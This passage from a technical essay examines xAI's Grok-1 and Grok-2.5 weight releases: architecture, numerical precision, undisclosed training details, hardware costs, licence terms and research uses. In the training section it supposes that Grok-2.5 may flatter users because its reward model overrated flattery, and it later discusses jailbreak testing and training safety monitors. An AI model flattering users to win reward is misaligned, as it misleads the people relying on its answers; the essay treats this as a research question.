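Early estimates of Grok-2.5's size varied. In the Hugging Face discussion *What do we know about the architecture so far*, started by amgadhasan, one person divided the 500-gigabyte download by two bytes per parameter and got about 250 billion parameters. Another estimated 260 billion, with 30 billion active. A third concluded that the model was the same as Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, because the configuration names the architecture "Grok1ForCausalLM". That name only specifies which code the software should load. People who looked at the sizes of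 the individual matrices got the correct figures, about 270 billion parameters in total and 115 billion active.

The guess of 30 billion was reasonable for a model of that size in 2025, and how far off it was shows how unusual Grok-2.5 is. Raschka describes the overall architecture as fairly standard but sees its eight large experts as part of "an older trend". Newer designs tend to use many small experts. A router that picks two experts out of eight has 28 possible pairs in each layer, while one that picks six out of 256 has about 369 billion possible sets. Smaller experts let a model tailor its computation more closely to each token without increasing the total computation.

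Most of the large mixture-of-experts models from autumn 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* have hundreds of experts and use between 3% and 10% of their parameters per token. The smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 has 284 billion parameters, about as many as Grok-2.5, but uses only 13 billion per token, roughly a ninth of what Grok-2.5 uses. It also needs less memory to store earlier text. The part of that memory that grows with the length of the text takes 6.72 kibibytes per token, compared with 256 for the keys and values in Grok-2.5.

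Raschka also compares the dense branch with the shared expert in DeepSeek's models, which processes every token alongside the experts the router picks. He notes that Grok-2.5's version differs slightly from the classic design because it is twice as wide as the other experts, but he considers the idea the same. The comparison seems fair in terms of function, but the proportions are very different. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model uses one shared expert and six routed ones for each token, so the shared expert does only a small part of the feed-forward computation, while Grok-2.5's dense branch does half of it.

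Some of the less common design details have remained in use more than the large experts have. Raschka's gallery lists several models from 2026 with normalization before and after each step, including one from October with over 500 billion parameters that also caps its final scores at 30. The gallery also lists muP multipliers in IBM's Granite 4.1. This does not show that other developers took the ideas from xAI, and Google's Gemma models have a similar arrangement of normalization layers.

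Raschka calls the dense branch a SwiGLU module, meaning that its gate uses the SiLU function, but vLLM uses GELU, as does xAI's Grok-1 code. The two functions have similar curves but give different values. The configuration does not specify which one to use, but vLLM is the better guide here because its developers had to make the model run.

Outside versions can contain errors. The default settings in the community version of Grok-1 specify the SiLU activation function instead of xAI's GELU, a rotary base of 100,000 instead of 10,000, and a maximum length of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. A different version on Hugging Face, written for PyTorch, uses xAI's activation function and rotary base. vLLM applies a cap of 30 to Grok-1's router scores by default, while xAI's code has no such cap. The effect on small scores is negligible (a 2 becomes 1.997), but researchers who need exact results should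 check any version against the original.

### Numerical precision

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Willison gives the size of the Grok-1 download as 318.24 gigabytes, which is close to one byte, or eight bits, per parameter. CAAI's figure of 296 GB is the same size in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger. xAI's *Grok-1* download page labels the file the "int8" checkpoint, meaning it stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers.

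Whole numbers can represent fractional weights if each group of weights has a scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.254 and the scale is 0.002. A weight of 0.0371 is 18.55 times the scale, so the file stores 19, and the model later multiplies 19 by 0.002 to get 0.038. The error is never more than half the scale, but that is large relative to a small weight such as 0.0007, which would become zero.

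The embedding table does not seem to be stored in this form, since the code has no step for unpacking it from 8-bit numbers. If the table takes four bytes per parameter instead of one, it adds 2.4 gigabytes. That would explain nearly all of the difference between the file's 318.24 gigabytes and the 315.7 gigabytes that 315.7 billion parameters would take at one byte each. The scales could account for the rest.

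The released Grok-1 is very probably a compressed copy of the model that xAI trained. Training changes weights by amounts much smaller than an 8-bit step, so developers keep them at higher precision until training ends. The code also supports this conclusion, because it defines the weights as 32-bit numbers and has a separate container for 8-bit versions with their scales.

Converting the file to a more precise format does not undo the rounding. For example, a PyTorch version, whose notes AlphaNeural reposts, stores the released numbers already multiplied by their scales, which makes the file larger but can't recover the original values. The loss is unlikely to matter for broad questions, such as whether two experts resemble each other, but it could matter for a study of very small weights. It may also be another reason why someone fails to reproduce xAI's benchmark scores exactly. xAI may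 have served the chatbot in 8-bit form to save memory, in which case the rounded weights would be closer to what users had.

Grok-2.5 was released at higher precision than Grok-1. Its configuration specifies bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds each number to within about 0.4% of its value, so small weights are not rounded to zero. At two bytes each, 269.5 billion parameters take 539 gigabytes, or 502 binary gigabytes, which must be what xAI means by "approximately 500 GB". The difference in units also explains why the early estimate of 250 billion parameters was too low.

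However, xAI's recommended command for starting Grok-2.5 includes an option that rounds the weights to 8-bit floating-point numbers, so anyone who follows the instructions exactly will run a less precise version of the model than they downloaded.

### What a configuration cannot show

A configuration records a developer's final design, but not the reasons for it or the alternatives. Raschka saw from the files of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that its developers had dropped the shared expert they had used in an earlier model. He guessed that they no longer needed it to keep training stable. Junyang Lin, one of the developers, replied that the shared expert had not improved results enough and that the team had worried about its effect on how efficiently the model would run. Lin added that there was "no straight answer".

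There has been no such reply about Grok-2.5. xAI may have added the dense branch because it improved results, made training more stable or kept the GPUs evenly busy, and the files are consistent with all three explanations. The European Open Source AI Index found no paper, preprint or training code for the model, any of which might have explained the choice.

The releases also leave out any experiments that xAI ran and abandoned. Both Grok models have 64 layers, for example, but nobody outside xAI knows whether it tried 48 or 96. A controlled comparison would help researchers judge that choice, but a finished model provides only one side of it. Raschka cites such a comparison from Google's Gemma 2 paper, in which a wider model with 9 billion parameters averaged 52.0 on four tests and a deeper one of the same size averaged 50.8.

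Even a complete list of settings can be hard to interpret. Grok-2.5's list includes "attn_temperature_len", set to 1,024 without explanation. The name suggests an adjustment to attention in texts longer than that, but vLLM's attention code doesn't use the setting. If xAI trained the model with such an adjustment, a copy running in vLLM will behave slightly differently from the original on long texts.

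The largest gap is between design and behaviour. A base model and the assistant that a developer makes from it can have identical configurations.

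## What the releases leave out about training

A model's behaviour depends heavily on its training, and xAI has published very little about how it trained Grok-1 or Grok-2.5. The table shows which materials came with each release.

| Material | Grok-1 | Grok-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | Yes | No |
| Post-trained weights | No | Yes |
| Training data | No, only a brief description | No |
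| Training code | No | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No |
| Reward model | No | No |
| Post-training recipe | No, only a mention of where the feedback came from | No |
| System prompt | No | No |
| Safety evaluations | No, only a mention of adversarial testing | No |

The entries for checkpoints and reward models are inferred from the size of the downloads. A single set of weights makes up all 770 files of Grok-1 and nearly all of Grok-2.5's 500 gigabytes, so neither download can contain a second large model.

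### What each absence prevents

xAI's release post describes Grok-1's training data only as "a large amount of text data". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) noted that the company gave no further details. According to xAI's model card, the chatbot was trained on internet text up to the third quarter of 2023. There is no description of Grok-2.5's training data.

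Without the training data, a researcher often can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a later model, discloses that an old snapshot of the company's own code got into the training data by accident, which gave the model an advantage on Cursor's coding test, CursorBench. Cursor could find the problem because it had the data. It left the test out of its published results and said that the exact effect was unclear. Someone who gives Grok-2.5 a maths exam from 2023 can check whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording, but a negative result doesn't prove that the exam was absent from training.

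Training code would show the settings xAI used and the order in which it fed data to the model. xAI says only that it used a custom system built on two programming tools, JAX and Rust, and BTW Media's *xAI open sources base model of Grok without any training code* pointed out the lack of detail. Outsiders could use the code to train a much smaller model and change one setting at a time to see its effect, though few could afford to repeat the full run.

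Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. To find out whether Grok-1 learned arithmetic gradually or suddenly, a researcher would need a series of them, but xAI published only the last one from pretraining.

A reward model is a separate network that scores an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. It is usually trained on human judgments. The assistant learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. If Grok-2.5 flatters its users, the human raters may have liked flattery, or the reward model may have scored it higher than they would have. A researcher with the reward model could check whether it favors flattery by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in that respect. xAI has not said whether it used a reward model for Grok-2.5, but the post-training recipe would at least show that.

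The system prompt is the set of instructions a company places before every conversation. The sample request in xAI's repository for Grok-2.5 contains a user's question and a cue for the answer, but no system prompt. A local copy may therefore be more sarcastic or less sarcastic than the Grok people remember from X, and that difference alone is weak evidence about the weights. A local copy may also differ because it lacks the chatbot's search tools. According to its model card, Grok-1 could not search the web by itself, so the chatbot depended on separate tools for recent news.

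The Grok-1 card mentions that early testers tried to provoke bad behaviour but gives no results, and the Grok-2.5 page has no safety information, only instructions for running the model. If a researcher found that a downloaded Grok-2.5 complied with 30% of a set of dangerous requests, they would have no figure from xAI to compare this with. They couldn't tell whether xAI accepted that rate in 2024 or whether filters in the product lowered it.

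xAI has documented some of its closed models better. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Grok 4 had no model card at launch. One followed, along with a card for Grok 4.1, according to the newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*, which found none for Grok 4.5 when that model came out. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes an official card for the current flagship that includes safeguard evaluations. On this point, the closed model is better documented than either of the open ones.

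### The missing half of each pair

The most serious omission is that xAI did not release weights from both before and after post-training for either model. Without both sets for the same model, nobody outside the company can find out which behaviours post-training added.

The Grok-2.5 release doesn't include the base model, so a researcher studying the model's political opinions can't tell how much of them came from post-training. The researcher could write 500 statements on disputed questions and record the probability the model gives to "agree" rather than "disagree" for each. Suppose Grok-2.5 gives "agree" 80% on one statement. If the base model gave it 78%, the opinion came almost entirely from the pretraining text. If the base model gave it 50%, xAI's choices in post-training moved it by 30 points.

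The same problem blocks work on the model's internals. With both the base model and the assistant, a researcher could subtract one set of weights from the other to see which layers post-training changed most. They could also copy activations from the assistant into the base model, one layer at a time, until it refused dangerous requests, which would help locate the source of the refusals.

Grok-1 can't substitute for the missing base model of Grok-2.5. The two models have different hidden sizes, so most of their weight matrices have different shapes and can't be subtracted from one another. Researchers can still compare the models' answers, but any difference would combine the effects of post-training with those of a new architecture and, very probably, new pretraining data.

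Researchers have two partial workarounds. They can feed Grok-2.5 ordinary text without the chat format, and it may continue the text much as a base model would. But post-training changed the model's weights, so this isn't a clean baseline. They can also post-train Grok-1 and compare the result with the original, which gives a proper before-and-after comparison, but of their own training rather than xAI's.

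A matched pair would even make up for some of the missing reward model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If training of this kind reaches its optimum, then for any two answers *a* and *b* to the same question

$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]$$

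Here *r* is the reward, *π₀* and *π* are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to give a flattering answer and a blunt one, and the trained model is eight times as likely to flatter as to be blunt, the reward for flattery was higher by *β* times the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08*β*. Real training stops short of the optimum and usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so a base model would allow only a rough estimate, but no one can make even that now.

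xAI could fix this for either model by publishing one more set of weights.

### How assessors score the disclosure

The European Open Source AI Index entry for Grok 2 covers twelve items, of which xAI fully provides only one, the final weights. The index found no information about the data for either stage of training and no datasheet, a document describing how a dataset was made. It lists a model card but notes that the card contains only usage information.

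The *xAI Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows xAI's disclosure habits, though it assessed Grok 3, a closed model, rather than the open releases. xAI scored zero on all 20 indicators about training data. On the 14 about computing resources and the development process, it earned one point, for disclosing that it owns the computing cluster. It earned another for publishing benchmark results when the model launched.

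Stanford CRFM applied a fairly strict standard. It gave xAI no credit for saying that it trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of earlier leading models, because xAI had not given a number of operations. xAI had also listed skills such as mathematics and coding, but lost the point for post-training because it had not specified which of them it optimised at that stage. Under its privacy policy, xAI may use people's conversations to develop the service, but Stanford CRFM judged that this did not identify which products had supplied training data.

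Grok-2.5 would score slightly higher on the same test. Stanford CRFM gives one point for open weights and another for describing the architecture fully enough to rebuild it, and it accepts a configuration file as that description. Grok 3 received neither point. If xAI publishes Grok 3's weights, as Musk has promised, the model would probably earn both, but its data scores would stay at zero unless xAI also changed what it documents.

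### How xAI's training has changed since Grok-2.5

xAI's own announcements are the main evidence for what came next. They are promotional and mostly give multiples instead of amounts, but they agree on the general direction, which is towards much more reinforcement learning.

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) introduced models that reason at length before answering. To train such a model, developers have it write out its steps, use a program to check the final answer, and make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This method suits mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answers. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI used mainly those two subjects for this training, and Grok 3's pretraining budget was at least ten times Grok 2's.

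Grok 3 mini, the smaller model, scored 39.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition with reasoning turned off, while its reasoning version scored 95.8%. The difference gives some idea of how much reasoning training adds, though part of it comes from the extra computation spent on each answer. Grok-2.5 predates the first reasoning models that xAI announced, so its weights probably reflect little or none of the training behind the higher score.

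xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI extended the checkable problems from mathematics and coding to many other fields. It also trained the model to use a code interpreter, a web browser and search tools for X, and to choose its own queries. Grok 3 could use some tools too, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* counts training in their use as a difference between the two.

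The total increase in training is uncertain. Musk, quoted by R&D World, said that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", from a tenfold increase to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement. If Grok 3's pretraining used ten times as much compute as Grok 2's, and Grok 4 added a reinforcement learning run as large as that pretraining, the total would be about 20 times Grok 2's. Musk may have been counting only the growth in reinforcement learning for the second step, or xAI may have enlarged the pretraining without saying so.

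The 2026 models added data from people and AI agents at work. Cursor says Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents work with code and software tools. By comparison, DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in total. In a post quoted in IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk wrote that this data was added in "supplemental training" on top of the company's V9 foundation model. This adds a stage between the original pretraining and the post-training, so a full before-and-after study of Grok 4.5 would need at least three checkpoints, one after each stage.

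The reinforcement learning changed as well. Cursor describes realistic work environments in which the model has to investigate a problem, use tools, recover from mistakes and verify the result. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, then large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Releasing all of Grok 4.5's training text would still leave out much of what the model learned from, unless the environments were released too.

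SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports a longer supplemental run that included text written by AI models. SpaceXAI then had Grok 4.5 rewrite the examples for supervised fine-tuning and used other models to filter out bad ones. Grok-1's fine-tuning had also used an earlier model, Grok-0, for feedback, but Grok 4.5 supplied the examples themselves. Some of Grok 4.6's habits may therefore come from Grok 4.5, and an outsider would need access to both models to trace them.

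The current flagship, Grok 4.7, has a new, larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the company also lengthened the reinforcement learning and weighted it towards problems that take many hours. The company trained the model to work inside Grok Bot, one of its own products, so the model is less clearly separate from the software around it than Grok-2.5 was.

### The lag in numbers

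A rough calculation shows how quickly a released model falls behind. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need about a sixth as much computation each year to reach the same level of capability. About 28 months separate the launch of Grok-2 in August 2024 from December 2026, and over that time the gains compound to

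$$6^{28/12} \approx 65$$

At that rate, a developer could now match the August 2024 model with about 1/65 of the computation needed then. If the published file is the December 2024 version, the gap is 24 months and the fraction is 1/36. For Grok-1, whose pretraining ended in October 2023, the fraction is about 1/290.

These figures are very sensitive to the yearly rate. A threefold gain a year would give a factor of 13 over 28 months instead of 65. The figures also exclude growth in the amount of computation developers use. The sixfold rate is an industry average, and xAI's methods may have improved faster or more slowly.

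## Hardware, software and licence terms

Anyone with enough disk space can download the Grok models. Most university groups would have to rent a machine to run one, and xAI's licence for Grok-2.5 restricts what they may do with the model.

### Memory for running the models

xAI's recommended command for Grok-2.5 rounds each of the 269.5 billion parameters to one byte, so the weights take 269.5 gigabytes. xAI published them in eight slices, one per GPU, which puts 33.7 gigabytes on each. The GPUs also have to store the keys and values of the text so far. At 256 kibibytes per token, a text of the maximum length of 131,072 tokens needs another 34.4 gigabytes, or 4.3 per GPU. The total of 38 gigabytes fits xAI's requirement of eight GPUs with more than 40 gigabytes each.

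The weights as xAI released them, at two bytes per parameter, take up 539 gigabytes. Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold them at 67.4 gigabytes per GPU, with about 100 gigabytes to spare in total.

Grok-1 is slightly harder to fit in GPU memory. The Vector Institute advised using eight 80-gigabyte A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, even for the 8-bit file. Versions that expand the weights to 16 bits are twice the size. One of them, *grok-1-hf* by the Hugging Face user keyfan, takes 631 gigabytes, which would nearly fill eight such cards.

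### Memory for research

Generating text takes less memory than other uses of a model because the software can discard almost every intermediate value as soon as it has used it. Researchers often want to keep those values or change the weights, which takes more. The table gives the memory Grok-2.5 needs for several tasks.

| Task | Calculation | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate text at 8 bits | 269.5 billion × 1 byte | 270 |
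| Generate text at 16 bits | 269.5 billion × 2 bytes | 539 |
| Run at 16 bits and keep all attention weights for one text of 8,192 tokens | 539 + (64 layers × 64 heads × 8,192² × 2 bytes) | 1,089 |
| Fine-tune small added matrices | 539 + 1, plus intermediate values | More than 540 |
| Fine-tune every weight | 269.5 billion × 16 bytes, plus intermediate values | More than 4,312 |

Recording attention takes a lot of memory because every head in every layer produces a number for each pair of tokens. For one long text, these numbers take up 550 gigabytes, which is more than the model itself. Copying each layer's numbers to ordinary memory before the next layer runs cuts the extra GPU memory needed to 8.6 gigabytes, but the full record still has to be stored.

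The list of 8,192 numbers that each layer passes on is much smaller. Saving it after each of the 64 layers takes exactly one mebibyte per token, so a million tokens take about a terabyte.

Fine-tuning every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight, two hold its gradient, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each step. Fine-tuning Grok-2.5 this way would take at least 54 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or seven eight-GPU machines, not counting the memory needed for intermediate values.

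Most university groups would instead freeze the original weights and train thin matrices beside them, a method called LoRA. Placing matrices of rank 16 (16 numbers wide at their narrowest) beside each attention matrix in Grok-2.5 would add 52 million parameters to train, which need less than a gigabyte. Training must also store intermediate values to calculate gradients. In the feed-forward networks alone, these take about 16 mebibytes per token, or 34 gigabytes for a 2,048-token example. A single machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has enough memory for this.

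### Rental costs

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour in November 2026 for the H100, a common 80-gigabyte Nvidia GPU. At that price, a machine with eight H100s costs about $31 an hour, or $1,250 for a 40-hour week. Fully fine-tuning Grok-2.5 on eight of these machines would cost about $6,000 a day.

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), whose prices were last checked in October 2026, gives list prices for a machine with eight H100s of $31.92 an hour from Lambda, $55.04 from Amazon and $98.32 from Microsoft. At Microsoft's price, a 40-hour week would cost over $3,900. Several providers had recently raised their prices, and Lambda was charging a third more than in 2025.

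AMD's MI300X looks like a better fit for this work, since it has 192 gigabytes of memory and Sarı gives a median price of $2.92 an hour. Eight would hold 16-bit Grok-2.5 and the full attention record in the table. But no MI300X listing was marked as available on 5 November, although the stock status of most was unknown.

The cheapest option is a heavily compressed copy. Unsloth's *grok-2-GGUF* provides Grok-2.5 at precisions from 16 bits down to one. The 3-bit version takes 118 gigabytes, and Unsloth reports that it runs at about five tokens a second on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 28 hours. The 3-bit version is practical for a small study of how the model answers questions, but it is a poor basis for claims about individual weights because rounding alters nearly all of them.

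### Software for Grok-1

xAI supplied Grok-1 with a short example program in JAX, which loads the weights and continues a test sentence. Its deliberately inefficient expert layer made it so slow that the Vector Institute tested Grok-1 on only three of the 57 subjects in MMLU.

Outside developers quickly produced alternatives. On 22 March 2024, five days after the release, the maintainer of llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, approved a code contribution, arki05's *Add grok-1 support* (2024). Three days later, HPC-AI Tech announced a version for PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use, in *314 Billion Parameter Grok-1 Inference Accelerated by 3.8x* (2024). On eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, this version produced text nearly four times as fast as the JAX code. Two other contributors, Xenova and ArthurZ, supplied a tokenizer that works with Hugging Face's standard software.

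Hardware makers used Grok-1 to demonstrate their products. Dell Technologies' *Running Grok-1 on JAX with Multiple GPUs* (August 2024) describes running xAI's own code on a Dell server with eight MI300X GPUs. The only change it reports is removing the version numbers from the list of required software packages.

AMD also made a compressed copy of Grok-1, documented in *Grok-1-FP8-KV* (2024). It rounded most of the weights to 8-bit floating-point numbers but left the routers and the final layer unchanged. AMD then measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. On a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose 1%, from 3.241 to 3.274. This suggests that 8-bit rounding does little harm to Grok-1's general ability to predict text, though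 an average can hide larger changes on particular questions.

### Software for Grok-2.5

xAI did not publish a program for Grok-2.5. It gave instructions for one inference engine, SGLang, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests efficiently. The tokenizer came in a format that SGLang could read but Hugging Face's libraries could not. alvarobartt, in *Grok-2 Tokenizer*, published a converted version at about the time of the release, and Unsloth later used it for the compressed copies.

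Other engines took longer to support the model. llama.cpp added support in mid-September 2025, about three weeks after the release. The change log in *model : add grok-2 support* records some of the mistakes. At one point the code multiplied the embeddings by their fixed scale twice, and a correction to the dense branch is marked "still not working".

Support in vLLM took four and a half months. On 5 September 2025, wenchen76 (2025), in *[Model] Add Support for Grok2*, posted a draft that ran but gave wrong answers. A standard attention routine also would not run because it did not support the cap on attention scores. Another volunteer, dangoldbj (2026), in *[Model] Add Grok-2*, wrote the version that the vLLM project accepted on 8 January 2026. Before approving that version, a reviewer asked for tests of the whole model's correctness.

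A model can still produce plausible text after a faulty conversion, so a group that wants to measure probabilities in llama.cpp or vLLM should first compare several hundred of them with SGLang's for the same prompts, at the same numerical precision. SGLang is the better reference because xAI recommends it.

huihui-ai, another Hugging Face user, wrote a script that joins the eight slices of each weight matrix. This helps someone who wants to examine the matrices directly, but the script comes with a warning that the merged model may not be correct.

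### Use and research tools

Hugging Face showed 9,066 downloads of Grok-2.5 for the month to 2 September 2026, and listed seven fine-tuned versions and ten compressed ones. The older Grok-1 seems to be downloaded more often. A May 2026 copy of the page for HPC-AI Tech's *Grok-1 (PyTorch Version)* showed 41,703 downloads in a month.

Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so neither figure is a count of users. Someone who only reads the configuration can add to the total, as can an automated test that runs every night. If all 9,066 monthly downloads of Grok-2.5 were complete, they would transfer about 4.5 million gigabytes.

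No company on Hugging Face's list of hosting providers offered Grok-2.5 in September 2026, although the page showed 92 requests for a provider. A group with a few hundred questions for the model therefore can't pay by the token there, as it could for many popular open models, and has to rent a whole machine or use a compressed copy. Providers probably see too little demand to keep eight GPUs busy with a 2024 model.

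xAI supplied no tools for studying either model's internals. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry stands for a recognisable concept, such as a language or a type of error. Google DeepMind published a large collection of these for its Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope, but a group studying Grok would have to train its own unless it could find one from another group.

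The autoencoder would be small compared with Grok-2.5. One that expands a layer's 8,192 numbers to 65,536 has about 1.1 billion parameters, and training it takes about 17 gigabytes of memory plus working space, which fits on a single GPU. That layer's activations for 100 million tokens would fill 1.6 terabytes. Most of the effort would go into running Grok-2.5 to produce the activations.

For Grok-1, HPC-AI Tech's PyTorch version is the natural starting point, since general tools such as NNsight can read and change activations in PyTorch models. The vLLM version of Grok-2.5 also uses PyTorch, so a similar approach could probably work. In either case, the group would have to find any incompatibilities itself.

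### The two licences

xAI released both the code and the weights of Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It replaced this with a licence of its own for Grok-2.5, which xAI (2025) last revised on 4 November 2025.

| | Grok-1 | Grok-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Can xAI withdraw permission? | No | Yes, the licence is "revocable" |
| Research use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed if the user follows xAI's acceptable use policy |
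| Use in training other models | Allowed | Not for general-purpose models, except modified versions of xAI's own |
| Conditions for sharing copies | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files | Include the licence and a notice, and display "Powered by xAI" |
| Effect of suing over the model | A patent suit ends the user's patent rights | Any intellectual-property suit ends the whole licence, unless it answers someone else's |

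The word "revocable" in the Grok-2.5 licence could cause trouble for researchers. The licence lists only a few events that end it: breaking its terms, going beyond the permitted uses and bringing certain lawsuits. A user could argue that this list is complete, while xAI could argue that "revocable" lets it withdraw permission at any time. Once the licence ends, the user has to delete the model and everything derived from it, including fine-tuned versions. Other groups might then no longer be able to repeat a study legally, a risk that Grok-1 does not carry.

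The rule on lawsuits is also broad. If a laboratory accepted the licence on behalf of its university, and the university's publishing house later joined a copyright suit over the text used to train Grok 2, the laboratory would lose its right to use the model, even if it had no part in the case.

xAI also requires every user of Grok-2.5 to follow its acceptable use policy, which it has since made much stricter. The version in force when the model came out, from January 2025, was a short list of prohibitions on crime, serious harm and deception. The current one, which took effect on 14 August 2026 under the name SpaceXSI (2026), also prohibits jailbreaking, reverse engineering, distilling and using outputs to develop competing models.

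It is unclear how much of the policy applies to a downloaded copy. The company wrote it for "our Service", and a model on a university's own server doesn't use that service. The policy also forbids copying, modifying and distributing the service, which the licence expressly allows for the weights, so the whole list can't sensibly apply. But the licence's instruction to follow the policy would mean very little if none of the policy applied.

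Jailbreaking is the hardest case under the policy. Safety researchers routinely try to get around a model's refusals to test how well they hold, but both versions of the policy forbid circumventing safeguards without the company's approval, and the current one asks for written consent. A cautious university might want that consent before testing a model, even if anyone can download it.

### Three research projects under the Grok-2.5 licence

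Clause 2 contains the term most likely to affect research, a ban on using the model, anything derived from it or its outputs to "train, create, or improve" any foundational, large language or general-purpose AI model. The ban exempts permitted modifications of xAI's own materials. But clause 4 states that the agreement "does not impose any restrictions or obligations" on the use of outputs, which, taken literally, contradicts clause 2.

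xAI could defend the ban by arguing that a specific rule usually overrides a general one, and that clause 4 is mainly about who owns the outputs. A researcher could reply that clause 4 is as plain as a sentence can be, and that courts often read an unclear contract against the side that wrote it. Both arguments are respectable, so a university lawyer would probably advise following the ban.

Publishing an interpretability result should be safe. A group that works out what Grok-2.5's dense branch does has used the model for research and has not trained another one. A reader might later use the finding to improve a different model, but may never have accepted xAI's licence. The risk is greater if the group applies the finding to its own language model, since it would then arguably be using Grok-2.5 to improve that model. A sparse autoencoder trained on Grok-2.5's activations is not a general-purpose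 model, so the ban shouldn't cover it, although anyone sharing it might need to include xAI's notice.

Distilling a small model is much riskier. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger one, and a researcher might want a student because it takes less compute to examine. If the student is a general language model, clause 2 bans the project even when it is purely academic. Clause 4 may exempt the text that Grok-2.5 has written, but a group that runs the model to train the student is also using the model itself, which clause 4 does not exempt.

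The exception may let a group get round this by removing layers or experts from Grok-2.5 and fine-tuning what is left, since that would modify xAI's model instead of creating a new one. A student model that only sorts film reviews into good and bad would also be allowed, because it isn't general-purpose.

A monitor is a model that reads another model's output and flags anything dangerous. Grok-2.5 could supply thousands of examples to train one, but whether the licence allows this depends on how the group builds the monitor. If it is a small classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", the ban on using Grok-2.5's outputs to train large language models does not apply. If the group fine-tunes an existing language model such as Gemma, the ban applies, even though the monitor has a narrow purpose. The group could avoid the problem by leaving Gemma's weights unchanged and training only a small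 classifier on its activations. It could also fine-tune Grok-2.5 as the monitor, but that would cost much more to run.

The August 2025 text of the exception, quoted in ZDNET's *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell*, allowed modifications of "Grok 2". The November text allows modifications of "xAI Materials", which would also cover any later model that xAI releases under the same licence, perhaps including Grok 3. Someone who downloaded the model in August 2025 may still be under the older terms, so groups should keep a copy of the licence they accepted.

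### The dispute over "open source"

Musk announced that Grok 2.5 "is now open source". ZDNET called this "open-washing", which means using the term for publicity without granting the freedoms it implies. It objected mainly to the ban on training other models and the lack of source code. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg, quoted by Outlook Business, described the licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms". Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* suggested "source-available" as a better label.

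Critics are right that Grok-2.5's licence is not open source. Open-source licences let people use the material for any purpose, including competing with its author. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not recognise the licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Grok-1 has an open-source licence, but xAI has not released details of its training data, so it too is only open-weight.

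Safety is one reasonable argument for restrictive terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of the rules developers set for users, reports that the harms Meta tried to train out of Llama 2 correspond closely to the uses its licence prohibits. Anyone who downloads a model can remove this safety training, but the licence still applies and gives the developer grounds to act against a company that openly sells a harmful version. It will do much less to stop someone who works in private, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers.

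The other argument is that a company may be more willing to publish an expensive model if its competitors can't use it to train theirs. Most researchers would be better off with a restricted Grok-2.5 than with none at all.

But xAI had released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 while it was still the company's best model, so it had not always needed this protection. By August 2025 the ban also protected very little, because competitors could learn from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were released under Apache 2.0 less than three weeks before Grok-2.5. Those models are no substitute for researchers who want to distil Grok-2.5 in order to understand Grok.

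## What researchers have done with the weights

Few published studies depended on downloading either Grok model. Grok-1 has one detailed study of its internals, an early benchmark test and some engineering work. Grok-2.5 may have no research paper. Many papers mention Grok, but they tend to be based on a newer Grok's answers, obtained through a paid interface, or only on Grok-1's published dimensions, which anyone can copy from the code without loading the weights.

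### Grok-1's experts

In a detailed study from June 2024, Lo and colleagues asked whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model learn different things or end up as near-copies. They compared Grok-1 with Mixtral 8x7B, a 47-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI, and DeepSeekMoE, an early 16-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

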